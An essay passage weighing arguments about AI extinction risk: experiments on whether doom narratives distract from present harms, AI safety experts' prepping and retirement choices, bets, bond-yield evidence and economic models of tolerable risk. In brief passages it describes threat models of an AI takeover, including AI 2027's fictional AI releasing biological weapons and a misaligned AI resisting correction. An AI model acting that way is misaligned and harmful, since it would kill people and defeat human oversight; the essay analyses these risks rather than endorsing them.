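Some critics say doomsday warnings distract from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who in 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The present harms these critics usually have in mind are biased algorithms, misinformation, lost privacy and deepfakes. Distraction is the only one of the main charges that researchers have tested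 with experiments.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

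The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
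| May 2024 | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 on a five-point scale; impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on ten-point scales |

Only the February increase was clearly significant after the researchers adjusted their results. The one result that supports the distraction charge, the fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, all groups also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

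These experiments are good evidence of how ordinary people react to a few headlines. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they are even weaker evidence about institutions. Someone filling in a survey can rate every harm ten out of ten, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same criticism, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

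Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined four supposed effects of that kind, such as more hype and investment, or politicians concentrating on future AI. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They found little support for any of the four effects. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, for instance, and in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs, since work such as removing biased material from training data could be a priority for present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

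Their evidence also predates September 2026, when extinction suddenly became a major political subject. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps had polarized the field and undermined policy just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention, but nobody has yet measured whether she is right.

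The charge is most convincing when applied to charitable funding. Thorstad complained on Into AI Safety that worries about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", which makes it harder to get money for other dangers. He also said that effective altruism had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps billions, away from work that can save a life for about $5,000. Haimes put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2024 at around $136 million. At $5,000 a life, that could have saved about 27,000 people, although the foundation gave roughly twice as much to global health.

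That is a real loss, but whether it was a mistake depends on how dangerous AI is. To save 27,000 lives in expectation, the $136 million would only have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by about one in 300,000. If the danger is imaginary, the money saved nobody. Critics who call the danger a "distraction" imply that it matters less than whatever it displaces, so they still have to argue that extinction is very unlikely or that the money can't prevent it.

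### The critics' own interests and circles

The critics have interests too. When Nick Clegg said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention, he ran global affairs at Meta, which was building advanced AI and had an obvious reason not to want politicians to restrict its future models. Gebru's institute works on present harms, so it competes with the advocates for attention. Thorstad is writing a book against longtermism and openly wants more money to go to current global problems.

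Guerrero-Saade's interests are less clear. He sits on the Frontier Risk Council of OpenAI, a company that many advocates want to restrain. But his employer sells protection against cyberattacks and might do better if customers were more afraid of AI, so his skepticism may be slightly against his employer's interest. The advocates' defenders need the same scrutiny. One of Swoboda's co-authors on the study works at the Future of Life Institute, and Brennan defended effective altruism in a magazine close to the movement.

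Critics form circles too, and many of them quote one another. People who consider AI extinction absurd rarely spend years studying it, so the skeptics who write about it are also an unusual group. Some have made their position almost impossible to refute. Techdirt's checklist defines a doomer partly as someone who makes up fake scenarios without evidence, so by definition no doomer can be right. Critics who accuse the advocates of holding an unfalsifiable belief should avoid making their own position unfalsifiable.

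None of these interests makes the critics wrong, just as the advocates' friends and donors don't make extinction less likely. Anyone can check Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis, whatever he hopes to do with the money. But LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is a bare number, with no reasoning to check. Readers who accept it are trusting his judgment, so they should examine his company and colleagues as closely as they would Yudkowsky's donors.

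## Doomsday prepping: what worried people do and what the risk justifies

Critics who call advocates "doomsday preppers" are making a claim about behavior, which is easier to check than belief. Some people in the AI world have bought remote land, planned shelters or stopped paying into a pension. But articles about them tend to group together technology billionaires, researchers at AI companies and advocates, although these groups have mostly prepared for different disasters.

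### Who has prepared, and for what

In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023) repeats the list and the dangers he had in mind, which were highly contagious viruses, nuclear war and AI "that attacks us". Most of what he listed is suited to viruses or nuclear war. Potassium iodide, for example, protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine but would do nothing against a hostile AI.

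Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has a compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The Nerd Reich's *Why Are Silicon Valley's Utopians Prepping for Collapse?*, a podcast episode that draws on reporting in Wired, calls it a $300 million bunker. Zuckerberg has denied that it is a doomsday bunker and compared the underground part to a basement. The compound is poor evidence that he fears a catastrophe. If he is worth about $200 billion, $300 million is 0.15% of his wealth, the same share as $750 for someone with $500,000. Very rich people also have ordinary reasons to want a strong room, and Zuckerberg isn't one of the people warning of AI doom.

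Bunker sellers probably know what worries their customers, and one seller's account suggests that AI wasn't driving demand in 2023 or 2024. In the spring of 2023 Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company builds bunkers, told The Atlantic that he didn't think any buyer had mentioned AI. His customers worried about nuclear weapons, meteors and the Yellowstone volcano. At the end of 2024 he was selling at least one bunker on most days, and callers were asking about models that averaged $500,000, according to Fortune (2024), but the disaster he described was a third world war. His customers' worries may have changed since September 2026.

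The best-known example from inside the AI companies is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2025), citing the book *Empire of AI*, reports that he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and assured them that entering it would be optional. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant to protect them from other people after OpenAI had succeeded, and would make little sense for someone who expected AGI to kill everyone.

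The advocates' own preparations became news in August 2025, when Business Insider and The Atlantic reported on them. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarizes the Business Insider report, starting with "Henry", an AI researcher who asked for a pseudonym and sees roughly a 50% chance that AI will become advanced enough to threaten humanity within a few years. Henry wants to build a bioshelter, a sealed space with high-grade air filters and three years of food, to keep out germs that someone might make with AI's help.

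Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur with similar worries, founded the company Fønix to sell such shelters for $39,000 each. James Norris, who campaigns for global controls on AGI, has built a "survival sanctuary" at a secret location in Southeast Asia and charges to help others do the same. Both men make money when other people are afraid, so a buyer should discount their estimates of the danger. An engineer could separately check whether the filters work.

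The claim that AI experts have stopped saving for retirement comes from *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), a report in The Atlantic. Nate Soares said he had stopped because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* added that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. This overstated Hendrycks's view, as he had said he expected full automation by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still around.

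### Six experts and their savings

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts what they were doing with their money. The table combines details from Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish account of the same report.

| Expert | Stated risk | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% chance of extinction within 100 years unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
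| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer and founder of a policy nonprofit | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement, partly for peace of mind |
| David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning, has turned down lucrative AI jobs and chose not to have children |
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade |
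| Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before and buys shares in AI-related companies |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

People's estimates of the risk don't predict how they handle their money. Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate and saves as much as he can. Gleave's estimate is much lower than Mowshowitz's, but he has changed his investments more. People also stop saving for reasons unrelated to extinction, so someone who has stopped may be optimistic about AI rather than pessimistic. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped because everything would be so different by the time he was 60 that he couldn't imagine leaving money in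 an account until then. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* points out that Elon Musk tells people not to bother saving because, he says, AI will make everyone rich.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Business Insider said that its six experts don't necessarily represent AI researchers in general, and reporters look for striking cases. The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse* cites a Finder.com survey in which American preppers spent $11 billion on gear in 2023, but that figure covers preparation for every kind of disaster. It doesn't show how many of the buyers were thinking about AI, or how many people who fear AI buy anything.

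### Why a shelter is little use against extinction

A shelter is worth having only if a disaster kills people outside it but leaves a world worth coming out to. The owner has wasted the money if nothing happens or if AI kills everyone. Private preparation helps only in disasters between those extremes, and AI could cause several of them.

| What happens | Would private preparation help? |
|---|---|
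| A cyberattack cuts off power or payments for several days | Yes. Water, food, batteries and some cash would be enough for most households |
| Someone releases an engineered disease | Perhaps. Good masks, filtered air and enough food to stay at home could save lives if the warning comes early enough |
| AI takes over much of the paid work | Savings would help, but a shelter wouldn't |
| Humans permanently lose control but stay alive | Hardly. A person in a bunker has no more say over the future than anyone else |
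| Everyone dies | No |

Some of the most worried advocates have made the same point in fiction. In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI waits until its biological weapons have infected almost everyone before it triggers them. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers", in a passage that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Henry's air filters wouldn't be much use even against the biological weapons, because he would already be infected before he had a reason to shut the door.

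A shelter could still be worth buying for the disasters in between. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. By that standard, a $39,000 shelter is worth its price to a single buyer if it has at least a 39,000 / 13,000,000 = 0.3% chance of saving their life. For a family of four, the chance needed is less than 0.1% per person. For Henry, the shelter would meet that standard if about one in 170 of the threats he expects were a disease that would kill him at home but not in the shelter. It isn't crazy to believe that, although the calculation leaves out the cost of food and maintenance and assumes that he gets inside in time.

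At Thorstad's figure of $5,000 a life, the money spent on one shelter could instead save almost eight people. People are entitled to spend more on their own safety than on strangers, but a shelter protects only one household, even when an advocate describes it as a response to humanity's danger.

Cheap preparation is much easier to justify. Some people worried about AI advise spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then going back to trying to prevent the disaster. If that costs $400, it needs only about a one in 30,000 chance of saving a life to be worth it, and the water and batteries will also be useful in a storm. Kirsch's scenario of a Covid-sized disaster is a better reason to follow this advice than Soares's scenario of extinction. The case for such modest preparation hardly depends on anyone's p(doom), and many governments tell citizens to keep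 similar supplies anyway.

### The charge that advocates don't live as if they believed it

Other critics complain that advocates don't prepare enough. The psychologist Paul Bloom described meeting a computer science professor who had just told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humans extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that his views had no effect on how he lived.

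The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have made the same point about money. Cowen suggests that advocates who expect disaster should bet against some markets or buy investments that pay off when prices swing violently. On this view, an advocate who does none of this either doesn't believe the warning or hasn't thought about it.

It would be unfair to call Henry paranoid if he builds a shelter and a hypocrite if he doesn't. But Bloom's question is reasonable to ask of somebody who claims 99%. There is evidence that people who really expect to die young plan differently. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who have studied AI and interest rates, cite research on Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi,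 people saved more and spent more on schooling.

One reply from advocates is that a sensible person plans for the futures in which the plan matters. If there is a 95% chance that everyone dies, retirement savings are useful only in the other 5%, so the decision to save depends on how much they would be worth there. Yampolskiy gives this reason himself, saying that he would prefer not to be poor if humanity gets the 0.1% chance of survival.

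His case is stronger than he makes it sound. The 99.9% risk covers a whole century, but somebody 20 years from retirement needs humanity to survive only those 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of that is 0.001^(20/100), or about 25%. Yampolskiy may expect the danger to come early, which would lower the chance, but it is probably still well above one in a thousand.

Timing is the main difficulty with Cowen's suggestion. Someone who bet against AI companies when the pause letter came out in March 2023 would have lost heavily over the next two years, whether or not AI eventually kills everyone. If it does, nobody will be alive to pay or collect on the bet. It also isn't clear which way a frightened investor should bet. Gleave fears AI and has bought shares in chipmakers and data-center companies, because he thinks AI might take his job and wants to own part of whatever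 replaces him. If AI stalls, he says, he'll lose money on the shares but still have many years of wages to make it back.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a formal version of Gleave's reasoning. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything but the preface. In the paper's model, investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance against an AI boom that displaces them. The shares could offset lost income, but they would not protect anyone from extinction. An advocate's share portfolio may therefore reveal their views on jobs but almost nothing about their views on extinction.

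Some advocates add that odd behavior would make them less persuasive. They are right that a campaigner who has emptied a pension to travel before the world ends is unlikely to impress a government minister. But this is also a suspiciously convenient reason for changing nothing, and it doesn't explain private decisions that no minister would hear about.

Conduct that a belief in AI doom specifically calls for is much more informative about whether someone holds it than emergency supplies such as a water filter. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone and that people might still prevent it has a strong reason to change jobs, turn down money from AI companies or give to organizations working on the problem. Krueger says he has refused lucrative offers. Soares has spent more than 12 years on the alignment problem. He told an interviewer in October 2026 that he does everything he can to stop extinction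 and "I don't think it's inevitable", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

### What the risk does to a pension

How much a worried person should cut their retirement savings depends on their chance of reaching retirement, and small yearly risks add up more slowly than many people expect.

A 10% risk of extinction per decade is about 1.05% per year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). At that rate, humanity has a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving the next 30 years, so someone who plans to retire then will probably need a pension. If the risk is 80% per decade, the chance of survival falls to 0.8% (0.2³), and the same person almost certainly won't need one.

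Both calculations assume that every decade is equally dangerous, but most of the danger may come in the years when companies first build superintelligence. If humanity gets through them, perhaps because someone solves the alignment problem or governments ban the most dangerous systems, later decades could be fairly safe. If the danger ends completely after ten years, the chance of reaching retirement is 90% in the first case and 20% in the second. The 80% pessimist is then 25 times as likely to need the money as in the original calculation.

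A simple model converts these chances into a savings rate. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to divide between the years before and after retirement, and would split it equally if sure of surviving. Suppose each doubling of spending is worth the same to them, so the first few thousand dollars matter far more than the last. If p is the chance of reaching retirement, the best share to save is p / (1 + p).

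| Risk in the first decade | Chance of reaching retirement if the danger continues | Share to save | Chance if the danger ends after ten years | Share to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% | 42% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 20% | 17% |

Someone with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% should save slightly less than they otherwise would, but the difference would be too small for others to notice. Bloom's question is therefore almost useless as a test of people near that figure. Soares's estimate of over 50% justifies a big cut, but under this model he should still save something. Saving nothing makes sense only if he thinks the danger will last or that money spent on preventing extinction now is worth far more than savings later.

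He might reasonably think that. But he has had this policy for about ten years, and humanity has survived. Anyone who copied him in 2016 because of a similar forecast would now be ten years closer to retirement with nothing added to their savings. People who stop saving because of a frightening forecast bear the cost if it doesn't come true, although their survival so far doesn't refute the forecast.

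The model also leaves out what the world will be like for the survivors. They will need less money if Musk is right about abundance, but more if Gleave is right about jobs, and in that case they may have fewer working years in which to earn it. Thorstad told Business Insider that he had slightly increased his savings because of AI. Fear of extinction is a reason to save less, but for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, fear of losing work could easily be a stronger reason to save more.

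It makes sense for worried people to start with changes they can undo, because forecasts such as Kokotajlo's have moved by years within months. They can save a bit less this year and catch up later, or keep more of their savings in an account they can use before old age. Selling a house or leaving a profession for good is much harder to reverse. Seven experts on AI or personal finance told Business Insider in January 2026 that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

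### A $100 bet on the end of the world

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a bet on human extinction. Because nobody could collect after extinction, Caplan, the skeptic, paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance in 2017. If humanity still exists in 2030, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

Suppose money can earn 2% a year after inflation. Over 13 years, $100 grows to 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129, so paying $200 in 2030 is like paying 200 / 1.29 = $155 in 2017. If d is the chance of doom before the deadline, the borrower's expected cost is $155 × (1 − d). He gains on average only if that is less than the $100 he received, which requires d to be above about 35%.

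Yudkowsky's own estimate is far above that, so he could expect the bet to favor him. Someone who accepted a 10% risk per decade should have refused, because their chance of doom over 13 years is about 13% and they would have been paying roughly $135 for $100. Refusing Caplan's terms therefore isn't evidence that someone is insincere about a 10% risk. Even someone who sincerely believed in a 30% risk should have refused.

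To gain from the bet, the borrower also has to spend the money before the deadline, either on enjoying life or on doing some good. If Yudkowsky had put Caplan's $100 in the bank, he would have $129 in 2030, which would be less than the $200 he owed if everyone was alive and no use to him if everyone was dead.

The loan is also fairly expensive, since doubling in 13 years works out at about 5.5% a year on top of inflation. A believer who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better, because the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. Caplan's acceptance of the bet is even weaker evidence of what he believes. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 at 2%, the bet gives him $200 instead of $129 if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, he loses the $100 either way. He should take the bet whatever his p(doom), as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

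The bet is a public record of the disagreement and commits Yudkowsky to something, but $100 is too little for anyone to infer from it how either man runs his life.

### What interest rates should show

If many people expected to die soon, they would all want to spend now and few would want to lend for 30 years. Interest rates would have to rise to attract lenders. Chow and colleagues applied this idea to AI. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, shared their argument in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), and they later expanded it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They examine what investors as a whole do with trillions of dollars, rather than what a few advocates do with their pensions.

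Their starting point is a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, including the chance that they won't be alive, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time. A greater chance of death raises ρ and gives people less reason to save. Faster growth also gives them less reason to save, because they expect to be richer later. Expecting AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich should therefore push interest rates up. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate would rise from 3% to 31% if growth rose from 2% to 30% a year.

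Chow and colleagues then put forecasts of AI into a model. They used a yearly chance of transformative AI that started at 2% and rose to 4%, and assumed a 15% chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. An even chance of transformative AI by 2032 should have added 6.5 percentage points to 30-year rates, but they had not risen by nearly that much. The researchers concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or investors were badly mistaken.

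According to the same model, we can learn little about extinction risk in particular from interest rates, because investors behave in nearly the same way whether they expect AI to bring paradise or to kill them. Raising the chance of misalignment from zero to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Real rates are much higher now. The best measure is the yield on US government bonds that protect the lender from inflation (TIPS). At auction, the ten-year yield rose from 1.843% in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*) to 2.438% in July 2026 (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). On 19 November it reached 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The 30-year yield was 3.19% on 23 November, about twice its level when Chow and colleagues wrote.

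The rise in rates began well before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September and the alarm that followed, and it has more ordinary explanations. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a German market report, points to high inflation and an expected rate increase by the Federal Reserve, and doesn't mention AI. Rates have also been higher without any such fear about AI. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a companion report.

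A risk of extinction adds roughly its yearly probability to the interest rate. A 10% risk per decade should add about one percentage point, a 50% risk about seven, and an 80% risk about 16. Someone who shared Soares's view of the next decade and thought clearly about the purchase would not have bought a ten-year bond at 2.9% in November 2026. But the ten-year yield rose by almost exactly one percentage point in the year to November, apparently for other reasons, so the bond market would look much the same if investors had come to agree with Hubinger.

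### Objections to the interest rate argument

Economists disagree about whether AI should raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), observes that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI leads to wonderful new products, a dollar will be worth more in the future, so people should save more now, which would push rates down. This objection applies to the argument that growth will raise rates, but not to the argument that the risk of extinction will, because better goods in the future are no reason to save if people don't expect to be alive to buy them.

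Caleb Maresca of New York University has a model in which AI speeds growth up from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution about inferring investors' expectations of AI from bond yields. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up. Since one economist can get either result from reasonable assumptions, a low interest rate is weak evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI.

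*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, this means each release led investors to expect slower growth, to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points, or to do some of both. The model can't distinguish doom from bliss, because money stops mattering after either.

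It seems unlikely that the release of GPT-4 calmed investors about extinction in the same spring that it helped alarm Geoffrey Hinton. Investors may instead have come to expect slower growth, or the result may be a coincidence. Fifteen dates in two years is a small sample, the Federal Reserve was moving bond prices for other reasons throughout, and the statistical test assumes that companies choose release dates more or less at random with respect to other news. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that each new model has made bond investors visibly more afraid.

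The hardest problem, which is specific to extinction, is that investors who foresee it may never profit. Markets correct mistakes because people who spot them can make money. Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise, and Paul Christiano has said publicly that he bet against 30-year government bonds. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. If a misaligned AI killed everyone overnight without warning, bond prices would have been wrong until then and nobody would have gained by knowing it. Chow and colleagues admit this, though they think it requires both a very sudden takeover and investors who ignore every earlier sign.

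They also point out that borrowing avoids the problem. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. They expect to repay only $5 on average, whether or not market prices ever reflect their view. An advocate could give the borrowed money to AI safety research. In practice, few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate, and lenders who ask about the loan's purpose may object to it.

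A bet like Christiano's, placed against a fund of long-term bonds at the end of 2022 and held since, would have gained roughly 32% before interest and fees. The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.6 percentage points over that time, and a fund with a duration of 20 years (a measure of how sensitive it is to interest rates) loses about 20% of its value for each point that rates rise. An investor who had no view about AI and only expected the Federal Reserve to keep fighting inflation would have made the same profit from the trade.

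## When the risk justifies public action

A risk can be too small for a person to reorganize their life around and still large enough for a government to act on, because a government decides for everyone. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone should hardly change how a person lives. In the savings model used earlier for pensions, it lowers the share to put aside for retirement from 50% to 49.7%. But in the United States, which has 340 million people, the same chance means 3.4 million expected deaths, slightly more than the country has from all causes in a year.

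Governments can also reduce risks that households can't reduce on their own. Nobody can buy a lower chance of misaligned superintelligence for just their own family. A measure that lowers that chance benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing, so people acting separately will spend too little on it. Flood defenses have the same problem, which is why taxes usually pay for them.

### Probability, effect, loss and cost

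For an uncertain disaster, a measure is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% and a measure would cut it by a tenth. In the United States, the measure would save 340,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 340,000 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $10 million, a bit less than the $13 million US regulators commonly use, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 for each American. If the chance is instead 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the same measure would save about 129,000 lives, worth $1.3 trillion.

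The least certain number here is the tenth by which the measure is assumed to reduce the risk. Forecasters have tried to estimate the chance of extinction, but hardly anyone has estimated how much a particular law would reduce it. The table shows the value of the measure if it has only some chance of working and otherwise does nothing.

| Chance that the measure works | Value at a 1% risk | Value at a 0.38% risk |
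|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 10% | $340 billion | $130 billion |
| 1% | $34 billion | $13 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

A $1 billion program of safety tests would be worth its price in every row, but a pause that cost the economy $1 trillion would be worth it only in the top row. The case for the pause therefore depends much more on whether it would work than on whether the risk is 0.38% or 1%.

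A measure can also backfire, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk and a 20% chance that it adds a tenth. On average it removes 1% of the risk, which is worth $340 billion if the risk is 1%. If the two chances are swapped, the measure does an average of $340 billion of harm at a 1% risk and $3.4 trillion at a 10% risk, in addition to its cost. A higher risk is therefore a stronger reason to reject a proposal that makes things worse, though advocates sometimes answer doubts about a proposal by pointing out how high the risk is.

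The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations, which makes the totals too low. It also counts a death in 2090 the same as one next year, which many economists would say makes the totals too high. And it works only for small changes in risk. Valuing 340 million lives at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much to prevent an extinction that was otherwise certain.

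### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models how much danger humanity should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. In the model, a benevolent planner chooses between two futures on everyone's behalf. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions and growth rises to 30% a year, but everyone might die.

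Their p(doom) has two parts. AI could be misaligned when it takes over, or it could start out well aligned, go wrong later and resist correction. With p₁ as the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned from the start and p₄ that it can't be corrected, the formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who puts all four at 50% gets 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways the AI could fail. Its goals might not include human welfare at all, or they might include some of what people need but leave out breathable air. Side effects of rapid growth might build up until they became deadly. An AI that everyone had come to depend on might also stop working.

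The planner's answer depends mostly on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year and that a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately.

| θ | Largest extinction risk the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 2, well-being is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Someone at 100 times the minimum has a well-being of 0.99, and someone at a million times has 0.999999. The second person is ten thousand times richer but hardly better off, so risking death to get there would be foolish. When θ is 1 or less, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, and the gamble looks much better.

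The baseline also accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting makes such a distant loss small.

The 0.28% figure, however, depends heavily on how far people's current consumption is above the minimum. The published results match a starting point at which people already consume about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. At that level, a planner with θ at 1.5 already has more than 99% of the well-being that consumption can ever provide. If people today consume only 47 times the minimum, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 9%, more than 30 times as high. A planner who tolerated a 9% risk would still reject the gamble at the odds many advocates give, but accept it at the odds most skeptics give.

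Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to make AI safe. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because an economy that grows by 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years, so people living on an eighth of it would always be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Even if the chances of AI being misaligned and of it later resisting correction were 1% each, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption.

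These payments are for complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. The model is a good argument that the world should spend much more on AI safety than it does, but a finance minister can't use it to decide how much.

### Why fear might weaken the case for prevention

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who accept that extinction is likely have less reason to prevent it, because the risk makes them discount the future more. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying of ordinary causes, M the yearly chance of extinction and b the birth rate. A selfish person discounts the future by roughly m + M a year, while someone who cares equally about their descendants discounts it by roughly m + M − b. If births exactly replace deaths, only M remains, because children can outlive their parents but no one survives extinction.

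A higher M therefore makes prevention less valuable, because the benefits of prevention lie in the future and a higher M makes the future count for less. If M is 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years (1/M), and cutting M by a tenth, to 0.9%, adds about 11 years. If M is 5%, humanity can expect about 20 years, and cutting M by a tenth adds only about two.

The result assumes that the danger is the same every year forever, that nothing people do affects it and that there is no other reason to discount the future. A constant danger fits asteroids better than AI, where most of the danger may come with the first superintelligence. Suppose instead that the danger comes once, and humanity can expect 100 good years if it survives. Cutting a 1% danger by a tenth then adds a tenth of a year on average, while cutting a 10% danger by a tenth adds a whole year. In that case a higher estimate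 of the danger is a stronger reason to act, so the paradox does not arise.

### Pascal's mugging

The cost-benefit rule has a well-known weakness, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks a passerby for $100 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives. The passerby thinks the promise has a one in a trillion chance of being true. Multiplying gives 1,000 expected lives for $100, so the rule favors paying. The stranger can overcome any remaining doubt by promising to save more lives. Critics say that warnings of extinction work the same way, because a large enough loss could justify anything.

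The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities aren't tiny. US regulators already act on risks of a similar size. They want a nuclear reactor's chance of a damaged core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% for the period to 2100 works out to about half that per year, for a far worse accident.

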